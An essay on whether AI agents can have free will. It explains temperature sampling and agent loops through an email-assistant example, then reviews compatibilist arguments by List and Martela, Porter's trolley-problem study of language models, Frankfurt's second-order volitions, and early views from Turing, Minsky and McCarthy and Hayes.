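# Free will, determinism and random sampling in artificial agents

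## What free will might require, and how a language model arrives at an output

Philosophers use "free will" to mean a kind of control that an agent has over its own choices and actions. They have argued about it since antiquity. The Stoic Chrysippus held that prior causes determine everything people do, but that an action is still up to a person when it results from that person's own choice. The Epicureans held that atoms sometimes swerve slightly from their usual paths, though historians disagree about whether Epicurus meant the swerves to make room for free will. Versions of both ideas remain in the present debate, and some philosophers now ask whether a computer program that picks among options could have free will, and on which theory.

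The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common accounts of the control that free will requires: the agent could have chosen otherwise, and the agent is the source of the action. A commuter who takes the bus when the train is also running seems to meet the first condition, while one whom a crowd carries onto the bus fails the second. Many philosophers require both conditions but disagree about how much each one involves.

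Whether a machine could have free will depends partly on the definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes free will as a capacity "unique to persons" that allows them to control their actions, which excludes any machine that is not a person. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines it more broadly as a capacity of rational agents to choose among alternatives. He breaks this into three conditions. The agent acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it has different courses of action open to it, and its own beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does (causal control).

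### Determinism and the positions on it

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. It could be true even if nobody could use it to predict anything. It doesn't make deliberation pointless, because in a deterministic world a person's thinking still brings about their choice, and different thinking would have brought about a different choice. Whether the actual world is deterministic is an open question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) describes the claim that quantum physics has refuted determinism as controversial.

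Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists usually see compulsion, whether from a locked door or a phobia, as the threat to freedom. Several of them say free will requires reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ.

Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Incompatibilists disagree about whether anyone has free will. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political doctrine) think that some agents do, and therefore that determinism is false. Hard determinists think that determinism is true, and therefore that no one has free will. The philosopher Derk Pereboom defends hard incompatibilism, the view that people lack the free will needed for moral responsibility whether or not determinism is true. He means responsibility that involves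 basic desert, which is deserving blame or praise just for what one did, apart from any good that blaming or praising brings about.

Most philosophers hold that moral responsibility requires free will, but the two are separate questions, since someone could consistently believe that people have free will and that nobody is responsible for anything. Whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all, is also a separate question, and none of List's three conditions mentions it.

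### The case against determined choices, and the case against random ones

The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument, which the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen set out in its most influential form in 1983. In plain steps it runs:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before there were any people, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that anyone does today.
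2. Nobody has any choice about what the world was like before there were people.
3. Nobody has any choice about what the laws of nature are.
4. So, if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about what they do today.

The premises look hard to deny, but the move to the conclusion is weaker because it assumes that lack of choice passes from one fact to another. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether an exploding sun ends life on earth, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends. The principle seems plausible in this case, but Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to it in 1996. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, although somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about the fact that it did not land heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same goes for tails. But somebody did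 have a choice about whether it landed neither way, because tossing it would have made it land one way or the other.

Van Inwagen accepted the point in 2000 and repaired the argument. On his new reading, people have a choice about a fact if there is something they can do such that, if they did it, the fact *might* be false. If someone tossed the coin, it might land heads, so the counterexample no longer works. According to *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, the repair makes the premises stronger and so easier to doubt.

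David Lewis had already raised a different objection in 1981. Suppose determinism is true, and Lewis kept his hand down at a department meeting although he was able to raise it. Had he raised it, the past or the laws of nature would have had to be slightly different, but it does not follow that raising it would have caused them to be different. Lewis argued that an ability to cause such a difference would be incredible, but that compatibilists need to claim only an ability to do something that would require one. Many incompatibilists find even that hard to believe. The disagreement is about what it means for the past and the laws to limit an agent. It may mean only that nobody can causally affect them, or it may mean that nobody can do anything that would require them to be different, in which case the incompatibilist wins the argument.

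Even if incompatibilism is true and some choices are undetermined, those choices may not be free. If nothing settled whether a person would accept or decline, the outcome looks like chance, and a chance event does not seem to be under anyone's control. Van Inwagen named this the *Mind* argument, after the philosophical journal where objections to chance often appeared, as Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) explains. Its proponents concluded that free will requires determinism. The luck objection to libertarianism is the same worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a roulette wheel spinning inside someone's brain: the person has no more control over the undetermined choice than over the wheel. Libertarians reply chiefly that a person's reasons can cause a choice without guaranteeing it. Hard incompatibilists are unpersuaded, and accept both the worry about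 determinism and the worry about chance.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the PhilPapers survey of late 2020, which was sent to 7,685 philosophers and completed by 1,785. On free will, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will. The rest gave some other answer. Among departments like those in the 2009 survey, the compatibilist share rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020, according to *Free will*, PhilPapers' results page for the question.

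Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the results may be affected by selection bias, and Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the figures as a guide to which view is true. The question is also a little rough, because it lists compatibilism and "no free will" as alternatives. A compatibilist could think that free will is possible in a deterministic world but that people lack it for some other reason.

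### From a prompt to a word

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each token is to come next in a given text. Tokens are words or parts of words. The model turns each token of its input, the prompt, into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then combines and transforms these lists using the model's weights, which are numbers set by training. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. It produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of tokens or more.

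Scores are not yet a word. The usual next step is sampling, which means drawing the next token at random according to probabilities that the program works out from the scores. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of drawing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to a power, and the sum runs over all the tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Whoever runs the model can choose the temperature, T.

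Suppose a model that handles someone's email receives a meeting invitation, and only three tokens are possible: "accept" with a score of 2, "decline" with 1 and "ask" (write back for details) with 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the probabilities in the second row below.

| Setting | accept | decline | ask |
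|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(Rounding may put a row's total off from 1 by 0.01.) A token that leads another by one point is 1.6 times as likely at T = 2, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 7.4 times at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates probability on the most likely token without changing which token that is. Greedy decoding takes this to the limit and always picks the most likely token. People also call it temperature zero, although the formula would divide by zero at T = 0.

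The draw works like a spinner with unequal slices. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, anything below 0.67 gives "accept", anything from there up to 0.91 gives "decline", and anything higher gives "ask". If the number is 0.80, the email assistant declines the meeting. At T = 0.5, the slice for "accept" extends to 0.87, so the assistant accepts the meeting with the same number.

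To produce a longer answer, the program adds the new token to the text, runs another forward pass on the result, draws again, and repeats. Each draw therefore affects every later score. Once "decline" is in the text, for example, the model will probably go on to produce a polite excuse.

### From words to actions

A language model on its own outputs only text. An LLM agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a goal, so that its outputs become actions. The tools are other programs that the loop can call, such as a calendar, a web browser or an email client. The memory is usually stored text from earlier steps or sessions, which the loop puts back into the prompt when it is relevant. The goal is typically also text, such as an instruction to keep Thursday afternoons free for writing.

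When the invitation arrives, the surrounding program puts the goal, the invitation and a description of the tools into one prompt. The model's output might be a request, in a fixed format, to look up Thursday in the calendar. The program recognises the format, does the lookup and adds the answer to the text. After more forward passes and draws, the model outputs a request to send a refusal, and the program sends the refusal. The loop ends when the output contains a signal that the task is finished, or when the loop reaches a limit on steps or cost. Usually the weights stay the same throughout, and only the text changes.

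Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which List quotes, describes AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". The email assistant clearly fits this description, and a thermostat arguably does too. List's first condition, goal-directed agency, is much more demanding because it requires something like beliefs and desires behind the actions.

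Determinism or chance could enter this loop through the computation, the draw or the surroundings. Engineers call a program deterministic when the same input always gives the same output. This describes one program, whereas philosophical determinism is a thesis about the whole world. A program could be deterministic in the engineers' sense while running in an indeterministic universe, or vice versa.

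The forward pass, the computation that scores each possible next token, is in principle fixed arithmetic. With the same weights and prompt, "accept" should get the same score every time, although rounding on parallel hardware can change it slightly.

Chance seems most likely to enter at the draw, which greedy decoding removes. Even in ordinary sampling, the numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator, which computes its whole sequence from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed and the same scores, the generator produces 0.80 again and the assistant again outputs "decline". With a different seed the assistant may accept, much as philosophers imagine a person choosing differently on a replay. An engineer could instead take the numbers from a physical source of noise, which would make the roulette wheel of the luck objection an actual component of the system. List thinks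 free will doesn't require indeterministic algorithms and that looking for them is a mistake. His test is whether the three conditions hold. A libertarian would still require something about the choice to be undetermined.

The surroundings are everything that reaches the prompt from outside, such as the wording of the invitation, the state of the calendar or a recently edited web page. These inputs vary constantly, and even a greedily decoded agent will take a different path when they change. If nature contains real chance, some of it will reach the agent through these inputs, but this gives little support to a libertarian account of the agent's free will. Even if somebody flipped a coin to decide whether to send the invitation, the reply to it would still follow by arithmetic, given fixed weights and greedy decoding.

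## The compatibilist case that some AI agents have free will

For a compatibilist, the fixed arithmetic of the forward pass doesn't rule out free will. But a falling rock follows fixed laws too, so compatibilists need a criterion that separates free systems from the rest. List proposes one that he thinks works for people, animals and machines. He sets out what an AI system would need to have free will, and leaves open whether any current system does.

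List starts from how courts use the idea of free will. A judge treats a premeditated crime as an exercise of free will, but not the harm a sleepwalker causes. The judge doesn't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or chosen his own upbringing. Nobody can do either, so a definition that required them wouldn't separate the two cases. List intends his three conditions (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control) to describe the ordinary abilities that a sleepwalker temporarily lacks. A skeptic could accept the distinction and still deny that the criminal deserves blame in the basic-desert sense. List says his paper is not the place to answer skeptics in general.

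### Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

For each condition, List asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to think that the system meets it. He adapts this test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict the same object in different ways. Someone can predict an alarm clock from its gears and springs (the physical stance) or from what its maker built it to do (the design stance). With some things, it works better to figure out what they believe and want and assume they will act sensibly on it. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and people use it to predict one another. If a colleague wants to catch the 5:40 train and thinks the meeting will overrun, we can predict, without knowing anything about her neurons, that she will probably leave early.

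For Dennett, if people can usefully predict something's behaviour across many situations by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then it is by definition an agent that has them. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence that the system really has the capacity they attribute to it, much as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but is not the ability itself.

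List's and Dennett's positions are closer than they first look. Suppose engineers could someday read from a model's weights exactly why it declined a meeting, so that nobody needed to mention its goals any more. On List's view, one piece of evidence for agency would get weaker, but the system itself would not have changed. Dennett also resisted the idea that better tools could abolish an agent. He argued that super-intelligent observers who never used the intentional stance would be missing a real pattern in behaviour.

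Dennett and List differ more over whether a free agent needs alternative possibilities. In 1984 Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who refused to take back his criticism of the Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. People regard this as a free act, so Dennett concluded that a free agent doesn't need alternatives. List replies that Luther was able to take it back but unwilling, because doing so would have meant abandoning his values.

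List's test also became easier to satisfy between drafts. The first version, from December 2024, required that it be "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. The final version, from August 2025, requires only "good explanatory reasons" for this view.

### Beliefs, options and control

List defines the beliefs and desires that intentional agency requires in minimal terms. A belief is a representation of what things are like, and a desire is a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. The email assistant's record that Thursday is free can count as a belief, and its instruction to protect Thursday afternoons can count as a desire, if each guides what the assistant does.

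One objection is that language models contradict themselves. A model may answer a question differently when another user words it differently, which suggests that it has no stable belief on the matter. Critics call such a system a "stochastic parrot", meaning that its outputs fit its inputs statistically but express no beliefs. List answers with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, and representing the world accurately may help it do so, just as accurate beliefs help someone who only wants to get from Prague to Toronto. On this view, whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), who found representations of space and time inside language models that were robust to changes in the prompt.

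Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence is a good reply to anyone who thinks a text predictor couldn't have beliefs. It is much weaker evidence that a particular model has beliefs about a particular subject. A model might have a stable representation of where Toronto is but no stable view about which meetings matter. The evidence is also about facts, while intentional agency requires goals as well.

A critic might still say that talk of goals is only shorthand for what the algorithm does. List points out that people can also be described at a lower level, in terms of cells and chemistry, and that this doesn't make it false that someone voted for a party because she liked its tax policy.

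He gets alternative possibilities almost directly from agency. An explanation by beliefs and goals assumes that the agent had several options, considered them in light of its goals and chose one on that basis. Economists explain shopping this way, and political scientists explain voting this way. People who ask why a machine did something also usually have an alternative in mind, such as why a self-driving car went through the junction instead of stopping. So if there are good reasons to explain a system as an agent, there are good reasons to say that it has options. (How a deterministic program could leave any options open is a separate problem, which List handles by distinguishing levels of description.)

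This step seems too quick to me, because useful explanations often assume things that are false. For example, engineers design working planes by treating air as a continuous fluid, although it consists of separate molecules. The inference is safer when nobody can explain the system in any other way, which is the stricter standard in List's first draft.

List thinks a free agent can be predictable. He dislikes alcohol and never orders it, so his friends can predict that he will order something else, but he still has a choice when he walks into the restaurant.

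For causal control, List gives a more exact test, which follows his earlier work with Peter Menzies. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the agent did not have that mental state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that mental state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

His example is raising his arm in a committee vote. Without the intention to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down, and in similar circumstances the same intention would have raised it again. The first counterfactual does not hold for the exact pattern of firing in his neurons, because if a few neurons had fired differently, he would still have had the intention and his arm would still have gone up.

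The same test applies to the email assistant. Suppose it has been instructed to protect Thursdays and declines a Thursday invitation. The first counterfactual holds if it would have accepted without that instruction. The second holds if it would also have declined an invitation from a different sender or one with a friendlier tone. The goal doesn't make the difference if the assistant declines most invitations whatever its instructions are, or if adding an exclamation mark changes its answer.

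When the program samples its tokens, there may be no definite fact about what the assistant *would* do, only a probability that it acts in a given way. The natural fix is to ask whether the goal makes a large and reliable difference to that probability.

List attributes any free will to the whole system and not to its hardware, just as we attribute free will to a person and not to their brain. For an LLM agent, the whole system seems to include the loop, the memory and the goal. Two agents could then run on the same weights, and one might have free will and the other not.

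### The chess computer and the thermostat

A chess program scores the legal moves and plays the one with the best score. This resembles considering options in light of a goal, so the three conditions might seem to imply that even a simple chess program has free will.

List avoids this by attributing free will only where viewing a system as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than not doing so. The chess computer can be described instead as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. Describing the thermostat as a switch that responds to temperature explains everything it does, without saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Describing these devices as making choices would credit them with richer capacities than they plausibly have.

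The thermostat case seems right to me, but the chess case is less convincing. List mentions in a footnote that if the rule can't be stated without the program's objective function, the plain description may not have eliminated choice. Dennett used a chess-playing computer as a leading example of an intentional system, because a human opponent does best by assuming that it wants to win and notices threats.

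The bigger difficulty is that an LLM agent has a plain description too. Its state is the text so far, and the weights and the random draw determine the next text. This description is as complete as the chess computer's, so the difference may instead be whether anyone can use the description. List says that if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible, the case for its free will resembles the human case. Nobody can work out from billions of weights why the email assistant declined a meeting, but nobody can tell from a strong chess engine's code why it gave up a bishop either, at least without running it. Someone who relies on infeasibility should probably accept that strong chess engines have a very narrow kind of free will. List leaves some room for this, since he says that judgments of free will may come in degrees.

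### Voyager and Spitenik

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela (2025) goes further and argues that some existing agents meet the three conditions. These agents are language models with memory, planning and the means to act, and he concludes that they have "functional free will". He told ZME Science that something has free will if an outside observer must assume it makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour.

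His real example is Voyager, an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one component picks the next task based on Voyager's surroundings and inventory. Another checks whether the attempt worked and, if it didn't, gives feedback for the next attempt. Voyager stores successful solutions in a library and reuses them in harder tasks.

Suppose the task is to get some rotten flesh, an example that *Lomekwi* (2026) uses. Players usually get it by killing zombies.

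- **Intentional agency.** Voyager has a goal, the flesh, and something that works like a belief, that zombies drop it. The belief comes from GPT-4's training, so Voyager doesn't have to discover it.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It could have chosen another task, such as mining. Once it has this one, it could write code to attack the first zombie it sees or to make a sword first.
- **Causal control.** A different task would have led to different code. When the code fails, Voyager writes new code for the same task.

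The retrying seems to me the best evidence. The goal stays the same while the circumstances and methods change, which is roughly what the second counterfactual requires. Explaining the same behaviour from GPT-4's weights would be hopeless in practice. According to a passage quoted in The Debrief's *Does ‘Minecraft’ Have Free Will?*, Martela considers explanation by goals, alternatives and intentions the only viable kind for both of his cases.

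The second case is Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone with the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. When sent after a particular person, it has a target and an estimate of where the target is. It can wait, change its route or give up, and it would fly somewhere else if it had a different target. Spitenik could plausibly meet all three conditions. But its abilities are made up, so it can only show that a weapon *could* meet them.

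According to *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's press release for the paper, Martela considers the two cases broadly applicable to today's LLM agents. One game-playing program and one fictional drone are limited evidence for such a broad claim. Voyager is also a favourable example, because its tasks are explicit and it is fairly easy to check whether it has the flesh. An agent that negotiates a contract or tidies someone's inbox has vaguer goals, and it's harder to say whether they explain what it did.

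One objection to both cases is that such systems act only when people set them going. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that it's better to see a machine's agency as part of a collaboration in which humans initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that a system can have free will while it is choosing, even if it is otherwise dormant, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues more generally that machines still act even if their agency is parasitic on human agency.

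I think the objection has some force against a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but it's weak against an LLM agent that runs in a loop. An employee who works only on assigned tasks still makes many choices about how to do them, and Voyager even chooses its next task, although people built it to explore.

List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but objects to the word "functional". Martela contrasts functional free will with "physical free will", and List worries that readers will take the first to be a lesser version of the second. List thinks there is no physical free will, because free will exists only at the level at which people describe something as an agent. He would therefore call Martela's functional free will simply "free will".

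### Whether the agent responds to reasons

Other compatibilists use different tests. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of reasons-responsiveness, most fully in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They ask about the mechanism that actually produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving. For someone to be responsible, that mechanism has to be moderately responsive to reasons, which involves two abilities:

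- **Receptivity** is the ability to recognise reasons. It must show an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons. Someone who would skip a concert if the ticket cost $500, but sees no reason to skip it at $1,000, isn't recognising reasons in any sensible way.
- **Reactivity** is the ability to act on the reasons recognised. Fischer and Ravizza set this bar low. It's enough that the mechanism would lead the person to act differently in *some* situation where there was sufficient reason to.

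They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which depends partly on how the agent came to have it. Unlike List, they don't require alternative possibilities. Responsiveness is a property of the mechanism, so a person can act from a responsive mechanism even if something unseen would have stopped them from doing anything else.

In the email case, a responsive assistant would make an exception if the sender explained that she was going into hospital on Friday, but not because the invitation was in capital letters.

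Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tested something like this. Porter set the temperature to zero and gave four models (two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic) a version of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car can kill either two pedestrians or its one passenger. The models rated each outcome from -100 to +100 and chose between them. All four chose to sacrifice the passenger. When Porter made the passenger the model's own "mother", all four switched to killing the pedestrians. Porter then raised the number of pedestrians until each model switched back, and repeated this with friends pleading. Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions and, if they saw fit, to change their moral framework.

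| Model | Pedestrians needed to sacrifice "mother" | The same, with friends pleading | Proposed changing its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20 | 500 | No |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 | No |

Porter's conclusion that the models show key features of compatibilist free will is stronger than the evidence supports. The models did respond to the number of lives at stake, which is a reason. But pleading from friends is mostly just pressure, and it moved Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 20 pedestrians to 500. Porter reports that the models, on review, said social pressure had unduly influenced them. Yet Porter's hypothesis fails only if decisions stay the same when the situation changes, so being swayed by friends counts in its favour, and even a thermostat would pass the test.

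Porter also reports one answer per model at each stage, without checking whether different wording would have changed it. Four of the ratings lie outside the scale, including one of -175, so the numbers may not come from any real weighing. The labels of the two options are swapped between the method and results sections. In the review stage, Porter asked the models to reflect on any "cognitive dissonance" they had experienced, then took their answers as signs that they had experienced some. Porter defines cognitive dissonance as psychological discomfort but also says that the models aren't conscious.

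Porter admits that the study used few dilemmas and few models, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The models only said what they would do and did not drive a car, so the study provides some evidence about receptivity, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but very little about reactivity.

### Whether the agent cares what it wants

Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test in 1971, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have desires about their own desires. Someone addicted to a drug may want to take it and also want not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt called the second of these a second-order volition, meaning a desire that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. A person has free will when they are free to have the will they want. The unwilling addict isn't free in this sense. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a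 "wanton", and the question of free will doesn't come up for wantons. He thought animals and very young children are wantons.

Most LLM agents look like wantons in Frankfurt's sense. The email assistant has something like a desire to keep Thursdays free and something like a desire to help whoever writes in, and it acts on whichever is stronger. It has no further desire about which of the two should move it to act. It could still have free will on List's conditions, so Frankfurt's test is more demanding here.

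Second-order volitions aren't obviously out of reach for AI agents, though. Suppose an assistant reviews its sent mail and writes in its memory, "I keep accepting meetings to please people. Stop doing that." If it then declines more often, a state about its motives is affecting which motive it acts on. This is what a second-order volition does, whether or not the assistant really wants anything. The review stage of Porter's study came close to this. All four models identified inconsistencies, three disagreed with an earlier decision and two proposed changes. But the models had been asked to look for faults, and the study didn't check whether the proposed changes affected any later choice.

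The standard criticism of Frankfurt, which Gary Watson made in 1975, is that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't clear why it should count as what the agent really wants any more than the craving does. This criticism applies equally to people and machines. If it succeeds, neither the note in the assistant's memory nor the addict's wish to be rid of the craving makes its owner freer.

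### Whether the goals have to be the agent's own

Some critics think no test of this kind is enough, because the machine itself lacks something free will requires. The biologist Keith Farnsworth, whom List quotes, wrote in 2017 that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is "their lack of being a Kantian whole". A Kantian whole is a thing whose parts exist for the sake of the whole and by means of it, such as a living cell, which constantly makes the components that keep it alive. An organism has a stake in its own survival, and its goals can grow out of that stake, whereas a robot gets its parts from a factory and its goals from someone else.

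List says only that this and similar conditions are more demanding than his own. A fuller answer is that an LLM agent that earned money online and paid for its own servers would be closer to maintaining itself than the email assistant is, but wouldn't have any more control over whether to accept a particular meeting. Self-maintenance seems relevant to where an agent's goals come from, but not to whether those goals control what the agent does. The origin of its goals matters if free will requires being the source of one's actions in some deep sense.

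*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, directly criticizes List. It accepts his three conditions as necessary but claims that they describe only "functional autonomy", the flexible pursuit of fixed ends without real-time supervision. Self-driving cars and language models doing routine tasks have this. Strong free will would also require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. The paper argues that caring about values requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride. On this view, no current AI system has strong free will, and moral responsibility requires still more, such as sensitivity to norms.

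One practical worry is that if sufficiently complex software has free will, developers can say "the system decided, not us". List has an answer because he treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which he says also requires a capacity for moral thought. Responsibility also isn't a fixed quantity, so giving some to the machine needn't take any from the company. Martela told ZME Science that people can blame a dog that attacks a child while the owner remains responsible, and that the developer of a drone likewise "still carries the main responsibility". The press release was less careful, saying that responsibility may *move* from the developer to the AI agent, which is what the critics fear.

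List argues that an intention can be the difference-making cause of an action when no particular state of the neurons is. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also misreads him here. It claims that he treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries that don't cause anything, which is nearly the opposite of his view.

The condition about ultimate goals is the more interesting part. It picks out something that the email assistant lacks and that people sometimes have, as when someone gives up a career they had built their life around. I see two problems with making it a requirement. First, most ordinary free choices, such as what to order in a restaurant, don't involve revising ultimate goals. The requirement must therefore be only that the agent is able to revise them, and it's unclear why an ability that a choice doesn't use should make that choice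 free. Second, if an agent revises its ultimate goals in light of its values, then the values seem more fundamental than the goals. Either the agent can revise those values too, by some further standard, or it stops somewhere at values it didn't choose, as people also seem to do.

The demand for consciousness depends on the premise that nothing can care about a value without feeling something. If that's true, a machine with no experience can't have strong free will, however it behaves. List rejects the connection because he thinks a being with no experience could in principle meet his three conditions. This looks like the point of disagreement, and observing what AI agents do won't easily settle it.

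### What one would have to measure

The rest is more open to testing. List's conceptual paper contains no experiments, but his conditions suggest some fairly specific ones for an LLM agent of 2026. Each would test one particular combination of model, tools, memory and temperature, since changing any of them could change the result.

Researchers could test for intentional agency with a prediction contest. One group would predict the agent's actions in new situations from its apparent goals and beliefs. Another would use only a non-intentional model, such as a statistical summary of which wordings lead to which actions. If the first group did clearly better, that would be the kind of explanatory advantage List is looking for. It would make sense to include a thermostat and a chess engine for comparison. The first group should have no advantage with the thermostat, and the chess result would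 show whether List drew the line for intentional agency in the right place.

Testing the two counterfactuals would require repeated runs. Suppose the email assistant declines 92 of 100 Thursday invitations when its goal is to protect Thursdays. If it also declines 90 of 100 without that goal, the goal explains almost nothing. If it declines only 6, the goal makes a big difference, and the first counterfactual holds about as well as it can in a system that samples. Testers could then keep the goal and vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the sender's tone or the order of the calendar entries. A fall from 92 to 88 would be compatible with the second counterfactual, but a fall to 40 would mean it fails.

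Changing the goal in the prompt also changes the text the model receives, so the agent might be reacting to the words "Thursday afternoon" without representing any goal. Researchers could check this by expressing the same goal in entirely different words, or by finding the internal representation of the goal and altering it without changing the prompt.

Reasons-responsiveness requires a consistent pattern of answers. If eight pedestrians are enough to change the agent's decision, nine or eighty should be too. Stronger reasons should generally move the agent more than weaker ones, and pleading or flattery should move it little. The test should also require the agent to act, in a simulation if necessary, and not only report what it would do. Frankfurt's test would depend on whether an agent criticises its own motives unprompted, and whether its behaviour is still different a week later.

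None of these theories sets a threshold for how well an agent must perform to count as having free will. Testing people on the same tasks would help to set one, since people's decisions also shift with the wording of a question and with which friends are present.

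## How early AI researchers explained free will in machines

List's test starts from an observer who wants to explain a system. Early AI researchers wanted to build one, so they asked what a program needs in order to choose among actions. Several came to see free will as a feature of how a program represents its own options, but they disagreed about whether such a representation is free will or only explains the belief in it.

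### Turing's random element

In the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machine thought, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a digital computer whose instructions include something like throwing a die. He noted that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He added that an observer usually can't tell whether a machine has a random element, because one that based its choices on the digits of pi would look much the same.

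In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 BBC radio talk, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He suggested two ways to reconcile these facts. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will but nobody can tell this from their behaviour. In the second case, even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be a sham. Turing didn't know how to decide between the two.

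Turing thought that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. He suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but said this wasn't necessary because it's easy to design a machine that seems random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. The pseudorandom generator used to pick a language model's tokens is such a machine. Turing didn't think randomness solved the main problem of how to program a computer to think.

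Turing assumed in both of his solutions that the deterministic machine itself has no free will. Later researchers mostly rejected that assumption or tried to explain why people make it.

### Minsky on why a mind finds a "will" in itself

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Marvin Minsky tried to explain why people are so sure they have a will but have trouble saying what it is. He considered one thing a model of another if someone could use it to answer questions about the other. In his account, a person's model of the world includes a model of himself, which he uses to answer questions such as how tall he is. To say what kind of thing he is, he needs a model of that self-model.

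In Minsky's account, people who use a model of themselves to ask how their own minds work recognise rules in some areas but not in others. They could put the unexplained areas down to chance, but Minsky thought that people resent control by chance as much as control by laws. He traced this resentment to childhood, when people learn to recognise and dislike compulsion. So they add a third area to the model, a will that is neither rule nor chance.

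This third area, the will, stays empty. Suppose a man believes he phones his mother whenever he freely decides to, then notices that he always does it after a bad day at work. The calls now belong to the area of rules, and only what he hasn't explained yet is left to the will.

Minsky offered this as a conjecture, without experiments. He concluded that we shouldn't be surprised if intelligent machines turn out to be as confused and stubborn about free will as people are, and that the strength of their convictions would be evidence only about their models of themselves. A language model's convictions may be evidence of even less, because a model trained on human writing could repeat human convictions about free will without consulting any model of itself.

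### What an automaton can do

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had a practical interest in free will. He wanted a program that decides what to do by comparing the results of the actions it can take, and such a program needs an exact meaning for "can". In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wrote that the program must be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

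In "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes treated the world as a system of interacting automata. An automaton is a device with an internal state that sends and receives signals. Its present state determines the signals it sends. Its present state and the signals it receives together determine its next state. Without outside input, the starting states determine everything that happens, so the system is deterministic.

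McCarthy and Hayes defined what one automaton, p, can do by supposing that its output lines are disconnected from it and fed signals from outside. In situation s, p can bring about a condition π, written can(p, π, s), if some sequence of these signals would eventually make π true. The signals that p's own program would have sent don't affect what p can do.

Take a much simplified version of the email assistant, connected to a calendar:

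- The calendar's state, c, is the number of meetings on Thursday, up to a maximum of 3.
- The assistant's state, g, is 1 if its goal is to protect Thursdays and 0 if it isn't. This state never changes.
- At each step the assistant sends a signal, x, which is 1 to book a meeting and 0 to book nothing.

The equations are:

c(t+1) = min(c(t) + x(t), 3)

g(t+1) = g(t)

x(t) = 1 − g(t)

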